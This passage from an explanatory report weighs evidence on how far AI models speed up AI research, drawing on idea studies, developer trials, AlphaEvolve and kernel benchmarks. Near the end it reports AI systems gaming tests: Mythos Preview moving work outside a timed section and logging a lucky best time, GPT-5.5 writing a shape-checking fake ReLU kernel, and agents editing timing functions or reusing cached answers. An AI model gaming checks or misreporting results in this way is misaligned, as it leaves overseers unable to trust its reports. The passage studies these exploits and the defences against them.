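In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned these ideas to 43 researchers, who carried out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the projects, again without knowing which ideas came from AI.

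| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas started clearly ahead but finished slightly behind. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the much larger drop for AI ideas is unlikely to be.

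Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. With the results, reviewers could see when it barely beat a simple alternative, and noticed other weaknesses, such as missing comparisons and high running costs. In six of the AI projects, researchers used automatic scoring instead of the proposed study with human raters to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusion.

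A laboratory that chose between such proposals by how they looked would therefore pick too many AI ideas and waste experiments on them. Still, the AI ideas scored only about 0.6 points lower overall than the experts' ideas, and they came from a model released in 2024. They also concerned only prompting, which takes few resources to test, so the result may not hold for new training methods.

Writing an idea had taken the experts about five and a half hours, and carrying one out took about a hundred. Getting ideas instantly from a model would therefore save only about 5% of the total time. To speed up research much, the model's ideas would have to be better than the researchers' own.

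### Testing ideas automatically

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a propose-and-test loop that removed most of the human labour. A model suggested ideas for training language models and wrote the code, and a fixed program did the rest. The model needed no autonomy, so these results apply directly to non-autonomous models.

One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The loop raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% that the best student achieved on the same task in a Stanford course. The winning method combined a simpler training rule with careful tuning. The other task was to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. The loop cut it from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. The loop had only ten rounds of 80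 ideas, but of the three models that Si and colleagues tried, all except Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving early.

Automatic testing means bad ideas waste much less time, provided that the tests are quick and hard to cheat. Here each experiment took minutes, but people still had to guard the scoring against cheating. During development, some of the models' changes let the language model see the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues also trained a model on the scores of its own ideas. The average quality of its ideas improved, but its best ideas got no better because it converged on a few that were easy to carry out.

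### Newer ideas and AI reviewers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in these papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. They matched the papers much more closely on which problems to study than on how to solve them.

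Some language models consist of many smaller networks called experts, and fetching the right ones from memory takes time. In one 2026 paper, researchers trained a model to reuse experts it had used recently. One AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which experts the model would need. Another AI proposal took the same approach as the researchers.

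An AI idea can differ from a human one without being worse, and the model that matched the most human ideas received the lowest ratings. So Zhong and colleagues also had 11 reviewers assess 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Researchers tend to drop failed ideas before publishing, while nobody had tried the AI proposals. Reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores. Most of the models were small or old. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the newer ones, beat the papers on soundness and contribution but trailed them by 9 points on expected success. The study included none of the strongest models of 2026, so it probably underestimates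 what a leading company could get from its own models.

Models might also help sort good ideas from bad ones. In the 2024 study, the best AI reviewer agreed with the experts only 53% of the time. More recent AI reviewers do better. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI ideas. The best AI reviewer agreed with their overall preferences about 73% of the time, but was less reliable at judging feasibility. In a small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

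But the experts in the 2025 study were poor at predicting which ideas would work, so a model that agrees with experts could make the same mistakes. To save compute on experiments, a model would have to predict the results better than the experts can.

### Anthropic's test of the next step

Most advice in research concerns what to do next in a project already under way. Anthropic tested this kind of advice at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, using a copy of Claude that knew the outcome to judge. The best model's win rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

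The selection strongly favours the models, because almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of beating a choice that had turned out badly. A score of 51% therefore doesn't mean that the model's judgement matched a researcher's. The improvement over five months is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

Claude, as the judge, might also prefer answers that resemble its own. It had information about what had gone wrong with the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any flaws in it had not been exposed. The AI ideas had the same advantage before researchers carried them out.

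The models won only about 20% of the time when the researcher's choice was already strong, so the judge evidently didn't just prefer whatever a model wrote. But that result can't show whether the models' suggestions at the detours would have worked.

If the model's suggestion beats the researcher's choice 64% of the time at detours and 20% of the time at strong moments, always following the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of all moments were detours. This rough estimate is harsh on the model, because suggesting the same strong move as the researcher doesn't count as a win.

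The test required only a written answer, so its results largely apply to non-autonomous models. The main difference is that a person would have to give the model the record of the work so far. In Anthropic's sessions, Claude was already involved and much of that record existed as text.

### A proof that people mainly checked

Much stronger evidence of good AI ideas comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable needed to join two towns. For decades, researchers had looked for a method that always finds one in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. They had a method that did this using random choices, but the best method without randomness was slower by a factor that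 grows extremely slowly with the size of the network.

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, removed that factor. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had spent roughly two years on the problem.

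People can also do more of the work of developing an AI's suggestion. An earlier version of *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) guaranteed slightly fewer spanning trees of a certain kind than the researchers wanted. GPT-6 Astra suggested that the full number was possible and offered an approach. The researchers examined that approach, then developed a proof with a substantially different structure.

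A non-autonomous model could have supplied the ideas in both cases without running experiments or controlling anything, while people decided what to ask and whether to believe the answer. This makes it hard to argue that AI without autonomy can't have important original ideas.

### Why a proof may flatter AI ideas

It is less clear that models are as good at inventing training methods, because a bad proof wastes much less time than a bad experiment. Suppose one idea in ten is good. If checking an idea takes an hour, finding a good one takes about ten hours. If checking takes 100 hours, as in the 2025 study, finding a good one takes about 1,000 hours, and the same model would seem far less useful.

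Mathematicians can even leave some of the checking to a computer. Aaronson describes two other AI proofs from the same week that came with versions in Lean, a formal language that lets a program verify every step. A model can then fail repeatedly without taking much of anyone's time. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI had solved 372 major open problems but less than 10% of those it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,000. A company could not afford thousands of failed training runs near full scale.

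A correct proof also stays correct, whereas a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Researchers had already stated the spanning-tree problem precisely and knew that a solution would matter, so the model didn't have to choose what to work on. Choosing well is a large part of research taste and could multiply the value of every experiment. Reasoning models also learn largely from problems with checkable answers, so proofs are close to the problems they were trained on.

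The difference is smaller for parts of AI research with quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster. Better reasoning could also help with expensive experiments if a model can predict which ideas will fail. But the 2025 study, which compared AI and human ideas after people had carried them out, used a model from 2024. Repeating the study with a model as strong as 6.2 Astra, and on training methods instead of prompts, would show much more about how far AI advice could speed up AI research.

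## Trials, field data and surveys of people working with AI help

Even good suggestions take time to request, read and correct, so they may not make people faster. METR first measured the overall effect on expert programmers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down.

### Trials that timed individual tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

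The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of almost 40%.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Together, these took roughly 15% of the time the tasks would have taken without AI, not counting time spent writing prompts. That is more than the 10% overhead in the earlier examples of Amdahl's law. The developers also knew their projects very well, including unwritten details that the AI lacked. Researchers who have spent years on one company's training code may have a similar advantage over a model.

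The trial measured time per task, not research progress. Participants both asked models questions and used early agents, so the conditions were fairly close to non-autonomous use. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, wasn't sure whether they had used agents at the start. But the models are now almost two years old, and the same participant found a slowdown much harder to believe with the models released only a few months later.

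Other early trials found gains, even with tools that could not act. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers given a tool that suggested code as they typed completed an estimated 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of 6% to 46%. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, also with a wide margin of error.

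METR (2026) repeated its trial beginning in August 2025, when agents were in common use, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates are also consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%.

The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

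Suppose that, of ten equally long tasks, AI saves 10% of the time on nine and 90% on the tenth. The average saving is 18%, but a trial that never includes the tenth task will find only 10%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low, and calls them very weak evidence about how much AI's effect had grown. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, filled in the missing tasks and developers using deliberately generous assumptions and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

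None of these trials compared an agent with the same model in a chat window. That comparison would directly show how much speed people lose when the AI can't act on its own, and it might be easier to run because nobody would have to work without AI.

### A company that doubled its output of code

Field studies don't require people to give up AI, but they can't separate its effect from other changes as cleanly as trials can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product. Developers had unlimited access to Cursor and to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

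The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The weaker result in older projects fits the slowdown METR had found in mature ones.

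The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. He and colleagues also regard the company as close to a best case. The study measured output, mostly from people using agents, but not how much the extra code achieved.

Human review didn't keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, the same as before. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewer checked rose from 19% to 84%.

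These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a strict rule on human review would have limited the growth in output. The number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two thirds, while the number of active developers rose by about half. If the company had kept requiring human comments on 39% of pull requests, as before, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they did, output per developer could have risen by little more than a tenth. Managers could have told people to spend more time reviewing, so the actual loss would have been smaller. But most of the doubling depended on people checking a smaller share of the work.

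This may be a sensible trade for an ordinary software company. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so quality didn't drop suddenly, although slower damage could still appear. A company that withholds autonomy from its AI so that people can see each step can't make the same trade without giving up the oversight it wanted.

Human review is also weakening at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators",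 the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### From more code to more software

A pull request is still an early stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain reaches finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier, and separated three kinds of tool:

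- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types and can do nothing else.
- Interactive agents edit files and run code while the developer watches and approves the changes.
- Autonomous agents take a whole task and return with a finished pull request.

The table shows the increase in each kind of output about half a year after developers adopted the tool. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

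| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

With all three tools, developers wrote 17 times as much code and made 180% more commits, but published only 30% more releases. Some of the extra code may just be wordier, but that can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues conclude that people are slowing the later stages, where someone has to combine the changes, check them and decide when the software is ready.

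They estimate how tight this bottleneck is with a chain of CES formulas, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The version that best fits the autocomplete data has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for human work at the later stages. With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, and autocomplete's measured effect of 10% is already at that limit. The formula assumes that people don't move any of the time they save on coding to the later stages. Moving some of it would raise the limit.

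Agents did better than this formula predicts because they also help after the code is written. A reasoning model that only answers questions could also do some of this work, such as finding the fault in a proposed change, explaining why a test failed or writing release documentation. Demirer and colleagues did not study chatbots separately, partly because people use them on many different platforms. The effect of a chatbot on releases is probably between those of autocomplete and agents, but the table can't show where.

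The table also doesn't show how much autonomy itself adds, because the autocomplete figures come from 2022 and the agent figures from 2025, when the underlying models were far better. Early users of Claude Code saw their gain in commits rise sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, although they were using the same kind of tool as before. A 2026 model that could only answer questions might therefore help much more than autocomplete did in 2022.

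Releases are also an imperfect stand-in for AI progress. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. An AI company doesn't have this problem with its research results, because it doesn't have to find customers for each one. Its equivalent of a release is an improvement that works well enough to go into the next model. If the number of such improvements rose by only 30%, running many more experiments would be of little use.

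### What people believe they gain

Staff at AI companies report much larger gains than either field study found. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Claude was by then running code and working through long tasks at Anthropic, so this is an estimate of how much agents increase output, not progress. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but finds the general picture plausible.

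METR surveyed 349 technical workers in more detail between February and April 2026. Half of them regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked.

Even the figures for value may be too high. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR found public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know how wrong the developers in its first trial had been, gave lower estimates than any other group. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, when that trial was measuring a slowdown, though the trial involved different people doing different work. The sample is not representative, since only about 2% of the people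 METR emailed took part.

METR expects surveys like Anthropic's to measure speed more than value. If the gap between the two were as large at Anthropic as in METR's survey, a factor of 4 in speed would mean a factor of about 1.9 to 2.7 in value. In Redwood Research's formula, that would make overall AI progress roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. The starting figure should be lower for a model that only advises, but none of these surveys asked people to imagine having the model without its ability to act.

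Anthropic relied on an earlier and much smaller survey for a safety decision. In February 2026, it argued, mainly on the basis of answers from 16 employees, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Their estimates of how much more productive the model made them ranged from 30% to 700%.

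METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found several faults with the survey. The lowest possible answer was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance of replacement would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. Anthropic followed up with the five people who first chose a higher answer, but not with the others. Anthropic then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

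METR also objected that the survey asked about the wrong thing, because AI could speed up research dramatically even if it can't fully automate it. METR's example is AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction. A model that only answers questions has less autonomy than that, but the objection applies to it too, since it could make researchers much faster even if it failed every test of whether it can replace them.

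### Scientists in other fields

Good evidence about researchers outside software is harder to find. A much-discussed study of AI and scientists that Aidan Toner-Rodgers posted in 2024 is no longer usable. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed the study and has no confidence in its data, according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

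Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. According to the paper, the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check all the ideas that AI will generate. The conversations were about agents, but a model that only answers questions could also propose hypotheses faster than scientists can test them.

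The resulting backlog can be useful if scientists or the model can tell which hypotheses to test first, because they then have better experiments to choose from. If they can't, the time saved on finding ideas mostly adds to the backlog. AI researchers have an advantage over most other scientists here, since a fixed program can run many of their tests overnight.

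## AI that writes faster code for AI training

Code speed is one of the easiest things for a fixed program to test, because the program only has to run the code and time it. Training code is also worth speeding up, since AI chips spend most of a training run repeating a few operations. A kernel is a short low-level program that runs one of these operations, such as matrix multiplication, on a chip.

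Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds. A chip can usually multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory, so a good kernel fetches a block of numbers once and does as much as possible with it. If every kernel in a training program became twice as fast, the same chips could run up to twice as many experiments. Most help with coding saves only researchers' time, but faster kernels also ease a shortage of compute for experiments.

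Writing good kernels takes rare skills and a lot of time. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation in Transformers. It appeared five years after the Transformer, and it took engineers two years after Nvidia's Hopper chips came out to adapt FlashAttention to them.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call it a coding agent, but it works as a propose-and-test loop. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any new version. A fixed program then repeats these steps:

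1. It picks a program to improve from a stored pool, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the engineer has provided.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, giving the exact lines to replace and the new ones.
4. The fixed program applies the edits, then runs and scores the result. It can start with quick tests so that bad versions fail cheaply.
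5. It adds the new version to the pool, which favours high scores but keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.

The model never decides which problem to work on, what counts as an improvement, which parts of the code it may edit, or whether Google uses the result. It also can't run a different kind of test after a disappointing score. In some setups a model suggests wording for later prompts or grades qualities such as simplicity, but the fixed program still controls when the model is called. AlphaEvolve's results therefore apply almost directly to non-autonomous models.

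Novikov and colleagues also tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter. On a mathematical task, it did worse when every prompt started from the same original program, and also when it used only a small model. So a better reasoning model can make the loop more productive without becoming more autonomous.

Each proposal takes almost no human time, but setting up the loop can take a lot. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Setup should be easier for kernels, because the goal is nearly always to compute the same answer in less time.

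### What Google gained

To multiply large matrices, a kernel divides them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It used half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half to test whether the rule worked on other shapes. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

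These two figures imply that the kernel was a small part of training. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its old time, which saves 19%. If that saving was 1% of total training time, the kernel had taken 0.01/0.19, or about 5%, of the total. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%.

A 1% saving on a frontier training run is worth a lot of money but adds little to AI progress. Pretraining algorithms at frontier scale improve by an estimated factor of 2.5 a year, so a 1% gain equals about four days of progress.

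AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. It sped up one FlashAttention kernel by 32%, but for a model already in use, not for training. It also simplified a TPU circuit, but Google's later design tools found the same simplification independently, which limits how much its discovery added.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives nearly the same figures as the paper but differs on the engineers' time. The announcement says that optimising a kernel went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, while the paper says it had previously taken several months. By either account, AlphaEvolve saved a much larger share of the engineers' time than of the training time.

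Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It reports that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs and had found, in two days, better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Some outside companies gained far more than 1%. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of molecules about four times as fast to train and run. Google's engineers had probably left much less room for improvement in Gemini's training code.

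### Anthropic's training-speed test

The starting code also matters in a test that Anthropic runs on every new model. Claude is asked to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, reports speedups of 16.5 times for Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

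Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. They also don't show that the model was 13 times as good as a person, since a person given several weeks might speed up the code by well over 4 times. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative because every model started from the same code.

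In this test, Claude worked as an agent that rewrote the program, ran and timed it, and chose what to try next. But Anthropic had fixed the goal and the scoring in advance, so a program like AlphaEvolve's could have done the running and timing. A model that left those steps to such a program would probably still achieve much of the speedup. Having a person relay each attempt through a chat window would be far more tedious. If the search took 200 attempts and the person spent three minutes on each, this would take ten hours, which is more than a skilled person needs to achieve the fourfold speedup.

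The system card also describes Mythos Preview exploiting the scoring in this test. The model found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the relevant calculations there, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores, and people checked the highest-scoring attempts by hand.

In another case, an Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview to speed up some code. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its notes was about 7.58. A fixed program could prevent this by running each version a set number of times and using the median. It would not automatically catch calculations moved outside the timed part, because the model would still write the code being timed.

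### Kernel benchmarks and fake speedups

Ouyang and colleagues built KernelBench to measure how well models write kernels. Each of its 250 tasks gives a model some code written with PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, and asks for a faster version. There are 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks. A program compares the two versions' outputs on five random inputs and times them. The main measure is

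fast_p = share of tasks where the new version is correct and more than p times as fast

so fast_1 counts the tasks where a correct kernel beats PyTorch at all. In early 2025, the best reasoning models managed this on fewer than 20% of tasks with one attempt each.

The same models did much better when a program sent back errors and timings and asked for another version. The best fast_1 scores rose from 12% to 43% for single operations and from 36% to 72% for sequences, but only from 12% to 18% for whole networks. The models did not have to decide what to run. Repeated attempts without feedback also helped. With 100 attempts per task, DeepSeek-V3 raised its score on sequences from 4% to 37%, but it never produced correct code for 34 variants of convolution, an operation common in image recognition.

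*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models available in May 2026 on the same tasks. The models answered without running any code, and the researchers kept the fastest correct answer out of five. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that seemed to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. After the researchers fixed two weaknesses in the scoring, the figure fell to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

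Most of the drop came from a fairer comparison. The original benchmark was run without a PyTorch setting that takes one line of code to turn on and makes matrix multiplication much faster on modern Nvidia chips, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The other weakness was that all the test inputs were positive numbers. One task asked for a faster ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test input's shape and returned any input of that shape unchanged. This kernel passed the original checks and scored a speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by also testing negative, larger and smaller numbers.

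The average of 0.88 understates how useful the kernels are, because GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half of the tasks, and a fixed program could keep the faster kernels and discard the rest. However, 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch, which could make them unusable for large models.

Agents exploit the scoring too. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) compares kernels with the fastest speed the hardware allows, and its checks rejected 14.5% of agents' submissions for exploits. The most common exploit was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required. Some submissions changed the timing function, and others saved the right answers during the correctness check and reused them during timing. *LARK* (2026) describes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. It recommends formal proofs because tests cover only the inputs tried.

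Withholding autonomy doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.5 wrote the fake ReLU kernel in a single answer, without being able to run it. Developers can make the problem worse by training a model to maximise its kernels' scores. During such training, *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) used another GPT-5 model to look for signs of cheating.

Google's engineers avoided much of the risk by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. In the Gemini kernel, it could change only the tile sizes, so a bad edit could slow the kernel but not make its output wrong. The FlashAttention edits could have made the output wrong, so Google tested each version on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final one was correct for every possible input. Checking only the final version takes far less time than reading thousands of proposals, so people can keep some real control over a fast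 loop as long as they can fully understand its final result.

### Why the early gains may run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. A robot can quickly pick every apple up to a certain height, including some that people have missed, but it can't reach the higher ones. People can reach the whole tree but pick more slowly. In the simplest version of the model,

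share of apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the AI's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and AI work, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and AI can pick. The second term covers the high apples and doesn't include AI spending, so no amount of AI spending removes them.

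Suppose people pick 10% of the remaining apples on a tree each year, and an AI picks the lowest 40% of the apples at once. People would have needed almost five years to pick that many. Afterwards they still pick 10% of what remains each year, so the AI has put them almost five years ahead without speeding up later progress. Running it again picks no more apples.

Anthropic's test showed a 52-fold speedup, while Gemini's training time fell by only 1%. The reason may be that the small training program in Anthropic's test probably still had many easy improvements left, whereas Google's engineers had already made most of the easy improvements to Gemini's training code.

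Cunningham and Shetty's main example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21% and was later used to train much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming tricks and saved about 1% each. An agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. Around 20 helped, together making training about 11% faster, but most only adjusted settings.

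AI can still beat experts on a narrow problem. Cunningham and Shetty cite a system that made a kernel used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, over 15% faster than the best human version. From a loose reading of the evidence, they estimate how much agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm before the agents stopped making progress. One passage puts the improvement at about what a professional could achieve in a week, and another says a month.

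A more capable model reaches higher, so each generation can bring another jump. Progress would sustain itself without further human work if each jump raised the next model's reach by more than the last. In the model, this requires

f(λ) × β > 1

where f(λ) measures how many apples hang just above the AI's present reach, and β is how much each picked apple adds to the next model's reach. If the product is 1.2, each rise in reach is 1.2 times the previous one. If it is 0.8, the rises shrink and progress fades. Nobody has measured either quantity well. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining has few low apples because each test takes so long, and that better prompts and tools for existing models offer more. Reach can also rise quickly. Their paper from April 2026 quotes the mathematician Terence Tao saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of a set of more than six hundred open problems.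 Later that year, AI supplied the main ideas for the minimum spanning tree algorithm, which researchers had sought for decades.

The argument applies to loops as well as agents, because a loop can also run out of improvements that its model can find. It applies less to advice, because the equation leaves out the help AI gives people, such as explaining why a kernel is slow or suggesting which harder improvement to try. That help could make people faster at finding both easy and hard improvements.

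In the model, the supply of possible speedups is also fixed, but every new chip and network design needs new kernels. If an AI loop could write them in days, researchers wouldn't have to wait years for the next advance like FlashAttention.

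## The dispute over AlphaChip and Google's TPU layouts

Faster kernels get more work out of existing chips, and AI can also help design new ones. The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system that only arranges components on a chip. People decide whether to use its layouts, and Google has used them in several generations of TPU. This would be good evidence that narrow AI without autonomy can improve the hardware AI runs on if the layouts are better than those of older methods, but chip designers have argued about that for years.

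### Floorplanning and macro placement

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks, such as a memory controller, and lay out each block separately. The blocks in this dispute contain macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and standard cells, which are tiny circuits that perform simple logical operations. Most of these blocks have a few hundred macros and between a hundred thousand and a few million standard cells. AlphaChip places the macros, which is one part of floorplanning, the job of deciding where the large parts go. Commercial software then places the standard cells and routes the wires.

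Long wires delay signals and use more power, so connected components should be close together. If they are too close, though, there isn't enough room for the wires. No known method reliably finds the best arrangement of a large block in a reasonable time.

Routing every wire takes too long to repeat for thousands of candidate layouts. Programs therefore estimate the length of each connection from the smallest rectangle around the points it joins:

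estimated length = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

For points at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (5, 3), the estimate is 4 + 4 = 8.

### How AlphaChip works

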